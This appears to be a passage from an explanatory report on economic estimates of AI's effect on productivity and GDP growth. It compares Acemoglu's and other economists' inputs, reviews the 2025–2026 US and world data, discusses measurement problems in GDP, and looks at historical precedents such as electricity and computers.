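Three of Acemoglu's four inputs describe AI as it was in 2023 or earlier. The exposure estimate is based on what people expected of language models soon after GPT-4 came out. The profitability estimate is for a different technology, computer vision. The labour savings come from the first version of ChatGPT and from a support assistant that predates it. The fourth input, labour's share of costs, doesn't depend on the state of AI.

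Some later studies use these numbers. In September 2025 Alex Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, doubled the exposed share of the economy to 40% but kept Acemoglu's 23% for profitability. Florian Misch and colleagues at the IMF also started from Acemoglu's estimates of exposure, profitability and savings in their 2025 study of Europe.

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues chose new inputs for three scenarios that run to 2030. The MIT Stone Center has put these inputs into roughly the same form as the older estimates. The table shows the new savings per task as percentages instead of logs.

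| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of these where firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving per task | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 0.7% in six years | 3.1% in six years | 13.4% in six years |
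| Points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

Acemoglu's estimate closely resembles the modest scenario, except that the scenario reaches the same gain in six years instead of ten. The saving per task is also nearly the same, so his 27% average across the tasks where firms use AI is not obviously too low, even though AI models have improved since 2023. The range of coverage that economists consider possible has changed more. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the share of all tasks that AI performs by 2030 as 4% in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and nearly a third in the extreme one. Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply 30%, close to the extreme scenario, although they allow ten years for it and assume a smaller saving on each task.

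Korinek and colleagues offer these as scenarios, not forecasts. The scenarios show how quickly the total TFP gain grows when several inputs improve together. No input is more than three times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but the total gain is 19 times as large.

### Other published estimates

Cunningham's draft survey, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), collects the assumptions behind more than a dozen estimates. Several of the estimates use versions of the same calculation with different numbers.

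Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek (2023) made the simplest estimate. They assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work makes up 60% of the economy, which would raise total output by 18%. They spread this gain over ten years, or about 1.8 percentage points a year, without deducting tasks that are unprofitable to automate. In a further scenario, they added one percentage point of growth a year indefinitely, because more productive researchers would produce more innovations. The 18% is a one-time increase in the level of output, so the combined 2.8 points a year applies only to the first decade.

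Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs (2023) estimated that AI could replace up to a quarter of current work. They expected this to add about 1.5 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth for ten years and to raise world GDP by 7%. The ten years begin only once AI is widely used. They noted that earlier productivity booms began about twenty years after the breakthrough, when around half of businesses had adopted the technology.

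*Miracle or Myth* (2024), by OECD economists Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, calculates US productivity gains industry by industry rather than using a single average as Acemoglu did. It assumes cost savings of 30%, then allows for industries buying from one another, which spreads the savings, and for workers moving into industries where AI helps less, which reduces the total gain. For a European Central Bank (ECB) paper on the euro area, Antonin Bergeaud had GPT-4 assess nearly 17,000 tasks. The consultancy McKinsey (2023) looked at generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

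| Estimate | Place | Points a year | Measure | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US | 0.07 | TFP | AI used on 4.6% of tasks, with a 14% cost saving |
| Penn Wharton | US | 0.15 | TFP and GDP | 40% of GDP exposed, 23% of that profitable, savings rising from 25% to 40% |
| IMF (Misch) | Europe | 0.2 | Productivity | Five years only, with different exposure in each country |
| ECB (Bergeaud) | Euro area | 0.3 | TFP | Acemoglu's method, adjusted for countries' readiness |
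| McKinsey | World | 0.1 to 0.6 | Labour productivity | Generative AI only, at different speeds of adoption |
| OECD (Filippucci) | US | 0.25 to 0.6 | TFP | 30% savings, with links between industries |
| Aghion and Bunel | Advanced economies | 0.68 | TFP | AI used on 30% of tasks, with a 23% cost saving |
| Goldman Sachs | US | 1.5 | Labour productivity | Up to a quarter of work replaced, ten years from widespread adoption |
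| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | US | 1.8, plus 1 from innovation | Productivity | 30% gain on all cognitive work |

Some rows measure gains in TFP and others measure gains in labour productivity. Over the long run, capital deepening makes a gain in labour productivity about 1.5 times the TFP gain behind it. The OECD's range of 0.25 to 0.6 points for TFP, for example, corresponds to 0.4 to 0.9 points for labour productivity. Goldman Sachs' 1.5 points of labour productivity would be about 1 point of TFP, not far above Aghion and Bunel's estimate. A later version of the OECD paper raises the TFP range to 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to the abstract that the Japanese blogger himaginary (2025) quotes in *奇跡か伝説か*.

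Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations is roughly 16 times Acemoglu's, according to adhikars11 (2026) in *AI Economics*. Converting labour productivity into TFP also narrows this gap. By Anthropic's own ratio between the two measures, its corrected estimate of 1.0 points a year is equivalent to about 0.6 points of TFP, which is still nine times Acemoglu's figure.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements attribute part of the spread between studies to different estimates of how exposed each industry is to AI. They also note that slow adoption or a lack of suitable skills can reduce the measured gains. Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, worked from investment in software, data and similar assets instead of task exposure. In the abstract of a talk for MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, he estimated that AI would add up to 1 percentage point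 a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. These figures are within the range of the task-based estimates, which is some evidence that the middle of that range does not depend entirely on one formula.

### The range in the White House report

The Council of Economic Advisers concluded in January 2026 that AI could raise GDP by anywhere from 1% to more than 45%. The upper figure comes from Robin Hanson (2001), who modelled machines that can do everything people can and found growth of 45% *a year*, whereas the other estimates are for the total rise in GDP, mostly over eight or ten years. The Council explains this difference in a note under its table, but not where it gives the headline range.

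The next-highest estimate is also weaker evidence than it looks. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS estimated that AI would raise US GDP by 20% to 45% over ten years. According to Cunningham, they assumed that AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, citing Goldman Sachs and Baily and colleagues, and then calculated how investment and trade between industries would amplify it. Their work is useful for studying the amplification, but it is not independent evidence of a large productivity gain.

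Most of the other estimates for GDP are far lower:

| Estimate | Rise in GDP | Period | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9% to 1.6% | Ten years | US |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% | Ten years | US |
| Oxford Economics | 1.8% to 4% | Eight years | US |
| McKinsey | 2.4% to 4.1% | Long run | World |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | Ten years | World |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 1% to 15% | Ten years | World |
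| Alonso and colleagues | 4.7% to 19.5% | Long run | US |

Cristian Alonso and colleagues' wide range reflects uncertainty about whether AI will mainly replace skilled or unskilled workers.

The Council of Economic Advisers also argued that recent data seem to rule out the lowest estimates, because AI-related investment raised US GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This does not follow, because the Council says in a footnote that the 1.3% comes before any productivity gains, whereas Acemoglu estimates the gains that AI brings to the tasks where people use it.

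### From one country to the world

Most of these estimates are for the United States or Europe. To work out the effect on GWP, multiply each country's extra growth by its share of world output and add up the results:

extra world growth = (share₁ × extra growth₁) + (share₂ × extra growth₂) + …

The United States produces about a quarter of GWP at market exchange rates. An extra percentage point of US growth therefore adds about 0.25 points to world growth if no other country gains. With purchasing-power weights, the US share is nearer 15%, and the same gain adds about 0.15 points.

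If AI raised output only in the United States, Acemoglu's estimated output gain of 0.9% to 1.6% would raise world output by 0.2% to 0.4% after ten years. Aghion and Bunel's TFP gain, which raises output by about 10% once capital has adjusted, would raise world output by 2.6%. If every country gained equally, world output would rise by the same percentage as each country's, so the spread of AI alone could make the world gain about four times as large.

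The answer is probably somewhere in between. Suppose AI adds 1 point a year to growth in the United States, 0.5 points in countries that produce another third of GWP, and 0.2 points everywhere else. World growth then rises by 0.25 + 0.17 + 0.08 = 0.5 points a year, and after ten years GWP is about 5% higher than it would have been.

Several studies find gaps of roughly this size between countries. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, a summary of a 2025 OECD study, estimates AI's addition to annual labour productivity growth at 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points in countries such as the United States and Britain and 0.2 to 0.8 points in countries such as Italy and Japan. The United States and Britain have more finance and information technology, where AI can help with more of the work, and their firms adopt it faster. Labour productivity in the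 G7 grew by only 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023, according to the OECD figures in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026). Even the OECD's slow-adoption scenario would noticeably improve on that rate, and an extra 1.3 points would triple it.

Gains also differ within Europe, though by less. In the preferred scenario of Misch and colleagues' IMF study, productivity rises by about 1% on average over five years, but by 2% in Luxembourg, more than four times as much as in Romania. Richer countries have more office jobs, which are more exposed to AI. Bergeaud's estimates for the ECB range from 1.5% over ten years in Ireland to 3.3% in Belgium. Misch and colleagues also estimated that regulation could cut Europe's gains by over 30% if it halved AI exposure in the tasks, occupations and sectors it covers.

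The same pattern would limit the worldwide gain, because much of the world's population works in farming, construction and other manual jobs that chatbots do little to speed up. The World Bank (2026) expects AI's effects to differ between advanced and developing economies and to depend on whether countries can create the conditions to benefit from it.

Trade spreads some of the gain to countries that adopt AI slowly, because goods and services that other countries produce with AI become cheaper to import. In *AI meets trade* (2026), Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the OECD modelled this for the OECD and G20 countries, which include large developing economies such as India and Brazil. In their central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per person, depending on the country. Exporting countries pass part of their productivity gain to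 foreign buyers through lower prices. This redistributes the original saving and adds to the world total only where cheaper trade leads countries to specialise more.

### How accurate the approximation is

Hulten's theorem is only a rough guide for large gains. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a task that makes up 5% of the economy by 90%. If people need a fixed amount of the task, the saving is 4.5% of total costs and output rises by about 4.7%. If they can use more of it in place of other things, output rises by more, for example by 12% if the task's share of spending stays at 5%.

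For the gains that most of these economists expect, this problem turns out to be minor. The MIT Stone Center compared the simple product of Korinek and colleagues' four inputs with the results of their full model:

| Scenario | Simple product | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.72% | 0.7% |
| Substantial | 3.24% | 3.1% |
| Extreme | 14.40% | 13.4% |

Even in the extreme scenario, the approximation is only about 7% too high. Errors in the inputs matter much more, since Acemoglu's results differ from Aghion and Bunel's by a factor of ten. However, both columns come from a single model and leave out the same channels.

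### What the calculation leaves out

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins with the four ways Acemoglu thinks AI could raise productivity: taking over tasks from people, helping people do their tasks better, improving tasks that machines already perform, and creating new tasks. Acemoglu's 0.66% estimate covers the first two.

Leaving out further improvements understates the savings if AI keeps getting cheaper. A firm normally hands a task to AI when AI becomes about as cheap as a worker, so it saves little at first. The saving grows later, as the cost of AI falls and wages don't. An average saving from trials in 2023 misses most of that growth. Arnon's study for Penn Wharton allows savings to rise from 25% to 40%, but over decades.

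Acemoglu argues that some new tasks will have negative social value, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online. This is a good reason not to count them as improvements in welfare, but a weaker reason to leave them out of an estimate of GDP, since GDP includes whatever firms sell. Arnon also leaves out new products and changes in quality, and for this reason he advises considerable caution in using his projections. The projections show a one-time gain that slowly levels off, with GDP 1.5% higher by 2035, almost 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075.

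Research may be the most important omission. In *Ignore the doomsayers*, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel argue that 0.68 points a year is a lower bound because it includes AI's help in producing goods and services but not in producing ideas. Faster research could raise the growth rate permanently, whereas the extra growth from automating existing work ends once every firm has adopted AI.

Aghion and Bunel left research out of their estimate because they could not measure its effect or say when it would arrive. They mention GNoME, an AI system that has suggested many possible new materials, which scientists still have to make and test before anyone can use them. They also give a reason their estimate might be too high. In their view, the large technology companies used their dominance after the digital revolution to discourage new competitors, which slowed growth. The same companies now control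 much of the data and computing power that AI needs, so they can keep out competitors from the start.

These economists also generally assume that people will still do most of the work. Misch and colleagues stopped at five years because their method does not capture longer-term transformations, and Briggs and Kodnani excluded physical work that would require robots. The Council of Economic Advisers left out artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could perform every intellectual task that people can, although it accepted that such AI could lead to explosive growth.

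Acemoglu's formula could not produce explosive growth with any inputs. Suppose every task is exposed, automating all of them is profitable, and AI reduces labour costs to zero. With labour at 57% of costs, the formula gives a TFP gain of 57% over ten years. Together with capital deepening, this would roughly double output over the decade, adding about 7 points a year to growth. Added to the usual 3%, that gives growth of about 10% a year, a third of the rate that counts as explosive. But besides saving its current wage bill, an economy in which AI does all the work for free could keep building more machines without running short of workers, and the formula has no term for that.

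## What the national accounts show so far

By late 2026 generative AI had been in wide use for about four years, and its effects had begun to appear in official statistics. Four economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reviewed the American data in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They found a boom in data-centre investment, rapid growth in adoption, and rising prices for some goods that data centres need, but only a small effect on productivity. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI.

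They think AI will probably have large and persistent effects on productivity, because people are adopting it widely, it keeps improving and it prompts further inventions. They think most of the change is still to come.

### Two ways AI raises GDP

AI investment adds to GDP as companies spend the money, and GDP rises a second time if AI later helps people produce more per hour. National accountants can calculate GDP by adding up spending:

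GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Suppose an American company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on chips and servers from abroad. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so US GDP rises by $40 million. The other $60 million counts towards the GDP of the countries that made the equipment.

The contribution of AI investment to growth depends on how much the spending changes from year to year. If AI investment goes from 1% to 2% of GDP within a year and half the equipment comes from abroad, it adds about half a percentage point to that year's growth. If it stays at 2% the next year, it adds almost nothing, and if it falls back to 1%, it takes half a point off. The boom therefore raises growth only while AI investment grows faster than the rest of the economy.

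US accounts have no separate line for AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, approximate it by combining software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment. Each category's contribution to growth is roughly

contribution = share of GDP in the previous quarter × 4 × real growth in the quarter

If computer equipment makes up 1% of GDP and grows by 8% in a quarter, it contributes about 0.01 × 4 × 8 = 0.32 percentage points to annualized GDP growth. The 4 converts the quarterly rate into an annual one, and the full formula adds a small correction for compounding.

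They then adjust for trade in computers and parts. They count only a fraction of these imports as investment, because the trade figures do not separate a household's laptop from a company's server. The fraction is the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods. They treat exports the same way.

By this measure, AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to US growth from the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, mostly through software and computers. The net contribution varied a lot from quarter to quarter because imports offset much of the investment whenever they rose sharply. The categories are also imprecise. They include new power facilities, which serve factories as well as data centres, but leave out networking equipment. Company accounts are similarly imprecise. Servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment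 at the end of 2025, since the company also builds warehouses.

Estimates of AI's contribution to growth are much higher when they don't subtract imports. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for some 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* points out that such calculations do not deduct imported equipment. They also don't measure how fast the economy would have grown without AI, because some of the builders, electricity and finance would have gone into other projects.

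Rising prices can also make technology companies' spending totals overstate how much equipment they are adding. Carollo and colleagues found that the prices of memory chips and software had risen enough to raise headline inflation. If a company pays twice as much for the same memory chips, its spending doubles but its real investment stays the same.

### The hardware boom in the world figures

The war in the Middle East slowed world growth in 2026, but investment in AI infrastructure helped keep it near 3%, according to IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva in KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026).

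The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment. The IMF forecasts 2026 growth of 2.3% for the United States and 10.7% for Taiwan, one of the suppliers. AI can already accompany double-digit growth in a single economy, as in Taiwan, but a small country can grow that fast by selling hardware to the rest of the world, even if AI doesn't make its customers any more productive. Taiwan's growth will slow once those customers' orders stop rising.

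The IMF also warns that companies are investing before widespread productivity gains have appeared. If AI disappoints and American share prices fall by 20%, the IMF's model puts world output 1.1% below its main forecast by 2028, according to Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026). Such a slump could happen even if AI were making its users more productive, as long as investors had expected larger gains.

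### How many firms use AI, and how much

The second effect, higher output per hour, requires people to use AI at work, and estimates of adoption vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts adoption at about 18% of US firms at the end of 2025, based on Census Bureau data, and at about 41% of individuals, based on a survey that asked about generative AI at work. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, 69% of businesses reported using AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

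These figures are compatible. The Census Bureau asks whether a firm has used AI in the past two weeks, and its headline figure counts all firms equally, whatever their size. Larger firms generally use AI more, so surveys with a greater share of large firms will show higher adoption. A company can answer yes even if only a few of its employees use AI.

The share of work done with AI matters more for GDP, and it is much smaller. American workers used generative AI in just under 6% of their hours, according to Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimates cited in Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*. Executives report a similar pattern. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption at typical US firms as widespread but shallow, and found that measured gains were smaller than the gains executives perceived.

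If people produce 15% to 30% more in the hours when they use AI, and they use it in 6% of their hours, total output rises by roughly 0.9% to 1.8%. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, that is 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points a year. This rough calculation assumes that people fill all the time they save with equally valuable work. Realtid reports a similar estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which put AI's contribution to productivity growth so far at about 0.25 to 0.5 points. Both estimates are several times Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year, though his is for TFP rather than labour productivity.

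### The latest productivity figures

US labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, above the 2.8% economists had expected, Mutikani reported in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*. Output grew at a rate of 3.7% while hours worked barely changed, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). These figures cover nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of US GDP.

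The growth is less impressive over longer periods. The table combines this release with long-run averages from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and revised annual figures from Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026).

| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
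| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the slow decade before, but only at about its average rate since 1947. Growth also slowed after 2024, just as more people began using AI at work. The energy shock may have hidden some of AI's effect in 2026, but it can't explain the slowdown in 2025.

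Early figures are unreliable. In March 2026 the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated productivity growth for the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, but by August it had lowered the estimate to 1.6%. Its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%.

### Whether AI caused the pickup

Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who co-wrote the customer-support study, does give AI some of the credit. In early 2026 he argued in the *Financial Times* that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the past decade. Output was growing strongly, and the government had just lowered its estimate of job growth by about 403,000, so fewer workers than previously thought were producing that output. He believes firms have finished much of the costly preparation for AI and are starting to benefit. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting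 US productivity* notes that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI and acknowledges the data are noisy.

Some of his numbers now look too high. He cited growth of 3.7% for the fourth quarter of 2025, but Mint reports an official estimate of 1.4%, which a government shutdown partly explains. He estimated productivity growth of 2.7% for 2025, and Mint estimated 1.9%. The official figure is now 2.3%, halfway between the two.

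Strong output with little hiring can have other explanations. Mint notes that output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of years since 1950. Tighter immigration policy may also have raised average productivity by removing workers from farming, construction and other sectors with low output per worker. If 1% of workers leave, and each produced half as much as the average remaining worker, average output per worker rises by 0.5% although nobody has become more productive.

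Mint also cites San Francisco Fed research that found underlying productivity gains close to zero after excluding the effect of the investment boom. If AI still added 0.25 to 0.5 points, either something else was holding productivity back or much of AI's contribution came through the new equipment.

Soto and colleagues looked for AI's effect on productivity by comparing US industries with different exposure to AI. The most exposed group included information, finance and professional services, and the least exposed included construction and transport. Productivity grows faster in the most exposed group, but it also did before generative AI, and they found no clear change in the pattern.

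Growth looks more promising in the information industry alone, where output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of 7.7% a year since 2010, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The industry employs only 1.8% of American workers but produces roughly 5% to 6% of GDP, so six extra percentage points of growth there add about 0.3 points to the national figure.

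However, this industry makes AI as well as using it. It includes software publishers and data centres, and a data centre can sell a lot of computing power with very few employees. When data centres sell more, the industry's output per worker rises even if nobody in it is using AI to work faster. Carollo and colleagues note that AI developers already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Similar jumps in finance or professional services would be better evidence that AI is making its users more productive.

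### How long a gain takes to become visible

Productivity growth goes up and down every year for reasons unrelated to AI, so a small gain takes a long time to stand out. Let σ be the standard deviation of annual growth, which measures how far a typical year is from the average, and let *d* be the extra growth from AI. The average of *n* years has a standard error of σ / √*n*. Economists usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before they rule out chance, which requires

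*n* = (2σ / *d*)²

After that many years, the chance of seeing a large enough difference is still only 50%, because random variation can hide a real gain. Raising the chance to 80% requires replacing the 2 in the formula with 2.8.

The table uses an assumed standard deviation of 1.5 points, a round figure for recent decades, and also shows results for 1 and 2 points. The last row shows a jump in productivity growth from 2% to 15%.

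| Extra growth per year | Even chance, σ = 1.5 | 80% chance, σ = 1.5 | 80% chance, σ = 1 | 80% chance, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points | 1,840 years | 3,600 years | 1,600 years | 6,400 years |
| 0.5 points | 36 years | 71 years | 32 years | 126 years |
| 1.5 points | 4 years | 8 years | 4 years | 14 years |
| 13 points | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |

Acemoglu's 0.07 points is too small to detect in the national productivity figures. Over the ten years of his forecast, the standard error of the average is 0.47 points, nearly seven times the effect. An extra 0.5 points, close to the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, could take a generation to confirm in the national data. Goldman Sachs' 1.5 points would probably be visible within a decade.

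These times are optimistic because they treat the growth rate without AI as known, when it is uncertain. Estimating that rate from the 2007 to 2019 average instead of the average since 1947 changes it by 0.6 percentage points, which is more than the whole effect in the second row.

The recent pickup in productivity growth could also easily be due to chance. Productivity has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster since the end of 2019 than in the previous business cycle, but annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the standard error over that period is about 0.6 points.

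Comparing industries or firms can show AI's effect on productivity sooner than national totals can, because recessions and oil shocks affect many of them together and so partly cancel out in the comparison. But the businesses compared have to be similar, and the industries most exposed to AI already had faster productivity growth. Interest rates might also react early, since investors can respond to growth they expect.

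A jump to 15% growth would be obvious in the first annual figure. In the business sector, quarterly rates ranged from −1.0% to 5.2% between the start of 2024 and mid-2026, so even one quarter at 15% would stand out. But one quarter would not be enough to show a lasting jump. US GDP grew at an annual rate of more than 30% in the third quarter of 2020, when businesses reopened after the first pandemic lockdowns.

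### What GDP misses or records late

Statisticians could also fail to find a gain because GDP doesn't include it. Free services are the simplest case. A paid chatbot subscription counts as consumption, but use of a free chatbot adds nothing to GDP beyond any advertising the company sells. If 200 million Americans each got $500 worth of benefit a year from free AI, the total would be $100 billion, or about 0.3% of GDP. If that benefit built up over four years, measured GDP growth would be about 0.08 points a year too low, a gap slightly larger than Acemoglu's whole estimate.

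Household use of AI can even reduce GDP. Someone who prepares a tax return with a chatbot instead of paying an accountant $300 gets the same return, but GDP falls by $300 unless they spend the money on something else. GDP has never counted most unpaid work at home, so AI that helps people cook, study or repair things barely affects it.

Quality is hard to measure too. If a software company raises its prices by 10% and adds an AI assistant, statisticians have to decide how much of the increase pays for a better product. Carollo and colleagues suggest that AI features may explain part of the recent rise in software prices. If so, treating the whole rise as inflation would understate real output. This could be a large problem in measuring AI's effects, because the executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues attribute their gains more to innovation and demand than to cutting costs.

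Statisticians often calculate the real output of services by dividing revenue by a price index. Suppose AI lets a law firm cut its fee for a standard contract from $2,000 to $1,000, and the firm writes as many contracts as before. Its real output hasn't changed, but it appears to have halved if the price index misses the cut. Soto and colleagues warn that falling prices can distort the figures in this way. They add that AI's contribution may be hard to trace because businesses use AI to make something else. A bank's AI subscription, for example, is an input, so any benefit has to show up in measured banking output.

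Statisticians count data centres and the software a firm writes for itself as investment, but not most of the time employees spend learning new tools and reorganising their work. This omission affects when productivity gains appear in the statistics. Measured productivity first dips and then climbs, a pattern Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve.

The national accounts can understate the productivity gain from AI at first and overstate it later. Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces $10 million worth of goods a year. It then assigns five employees to redesign its work around AI, and output falls to $9.5 million. The redesign is valuable, but the accounts show only a 5% fall in output per worker. A year later the five return to their old jobs, and the new methods raise output to $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 16%, although the firm's capacity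 has risen by only 10%.

Brynjolfsson's case depends on this second stage having begun. Economists observed similar delays with electricity and computers, so weak productivity growth today doesn't rule out larger gains later. But the theory is hard to test with national data alone, because it can explain slow growth as preparation and fast growth as the result. A better test would be whether the firms that reorganised earliest are now pulling ahead of similar firms that didn't.

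Some errors make AI look more valuable than it is. GDP includes spending on new chips but doesn't subtract the wear on old ones. If $100 billion worth of chips last five years, companies must spend about $20 billion a year to replace them, and that spending counts toward GDP even though it adds no capacity.

### The shrinking weight of cheap goods

When a product becomes very cheap, further increases in its quantity have less effect on GDP. A product's contribution to real growth roughly equals its share of spending times the growth in its quantity. If people spend 5% of their income on computing and its quantity grows by 50% a year, computing adds 2.5 percentage points to annual growth. If falling prices reduce its share of spending to 0.5%, the same 50% growth adds only 0.25 points.

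AI could answer a thousand times as many questions each year without raising GDP very much. This would not simply be a measurement error, because people who already have plenty of cheap computing may place little value on having more, and GDP reflects what the last unit is worth to them. It leaves out most of the benefit they get from earlier units, for which they would have paid far more.

### Whether the errors could hide an explosion

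Let *u* be the share of everything people produce that statisticians fail to count. Measured growth depends on how this share changes from one year to the next:

1 + measured growth = (1 + true growth) × (1 − *u*₁) / (1 − *u*₀)

A constant share has no effect on the growth rate, because it cancels out. To hide growth, the uncounted share has to keep rising.

It is quite possible that the national accounts miss small gains from AI. If true growth is 2.5% a year and statisticians report 2%, the uncounted share of output has to rise from zero to about 5% after ten years. Free services, better products and unrecorded investment could plausibly account for that. For the accounts to miss Acemoglu's estimated gain of 0.07 percentage points a year, the uncounted share would need to rise by only 0.7% of output over the same period.

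Explosive growth would be far harder to miss. If true growth were 15% a year and statisticians reported 2%, they would have to overlook 45% of output after five years and 70% after ten. Output would double in the first five years, and nearly all of the increase would have to be things nobody sells at a recorded price. Firms couldn't put that much into unrecorded training and reorganisation without a collapse in the goods and services they sell.

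The shrinking weight of cheap goods could hide extremely fast growth in AI services alone. But if homes, transport, medical care and food stayed about as scarce as before, the whole economy would not be growing explosively by Davidson's definition, which is based on GWP. If AI made those things abundant too, people would see the new buildings, vehicles and power stations. Even if statisticians missed a third of 15% annual growth, they would still report 10%.

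## What past technologies and past accelerations did to growth

Economic history offers two precedents for AI that suggest different outcomes. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, as Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), even though electricity, car engines and computers arrived in that period. Over the last ten thousand years, however, growth has sped up. The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, while its earliest doublings probably took thousands of years, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).

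### Steady growth through electricity and computers

Incomes that grow 2% a year are about 20 times as high after 150 years. Economists credit much of this growth to general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Yet the effect of any one of them is hard to see on a chart of growth rates, as the economist Matt Clancy points out in *The Great Inflection*, a debate with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that grew out of their exchanges in 2023.

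The productivity gains from a new technology can come decades after its introduction. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but productivity in US manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who switched to electricity often just replaced the engine with a large motor. They gained far more once they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work.

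Computers were also slow to raise productivity growth. Intel began selling the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US labour productivity growth then rose from about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to nearly 3% over the next decade, before falling back.

If AI followed the same timetables, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, its main effect would come in the 2040s or the 2060s. It will probably come sooner, because firms can use AI on computers they already own, whereas they had to wire their buildings to use electricity. They may still need years to reorganise their work.

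Aghion and Bunel used the same two technologies to estimate AI's effect on growth, as an alternative to their task-based calculation. If AI does as much as electricity did in the United States in the 1920s, it will add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years. If it does as much as digital technology did around 2000, it will add 0.8 points. Output would end up about 13% higher in the first case and 8% higher in the second.

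These comparisons use each technology's best decade. Electricity's extra 13% comes to less than 0.3 percentage points a year when spread over the period from Edison's power stations to 1929. Digital technology's 8% comes to about the same when spread over 1971 to 2005. These averages are too low because they leave out any gains before and after each boom, but they help explain why the long-run trend looks so smooth.

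### Two explanations for the steady trend

The simplest explanation for the trend is that each technology added little to growth. Electricity may have transformed factories and homes, but the economy is large, and most of it improves for other reasons.

The other explanation is that growth would have slowed without new technologies. Clancy illustrates this with a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose inventing gets harder, so that each task takes 1% more work every year, but machines also take over 1% of the tasks every year, and the people who used to do them move to the tasks that remain. The two changes cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. Growth would have fallen without automation, but this effect isn't visible in the growth rate.

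The slow periods between booms are some evidence for the second explanation. US productivity growth was about 1.5% a year before the digital boom and again from 2007 to 2019. The long-run average of 2% includes several booms, so growth may fall short of it without another one. The evidence isn't conclusive, because oil shocks and recessions also affected the slow periods.

The choice between these explanations matters for forecasts. If productivity growth without AI would be 2%, an AI boom that adds 0.8 percentage points raises it to 2.8%. If growth would otherwise fade to 1.2%, the same boom only brings it back to 2%. AI would add the same amount in both cases, but in the second case the growth rate would look normal.

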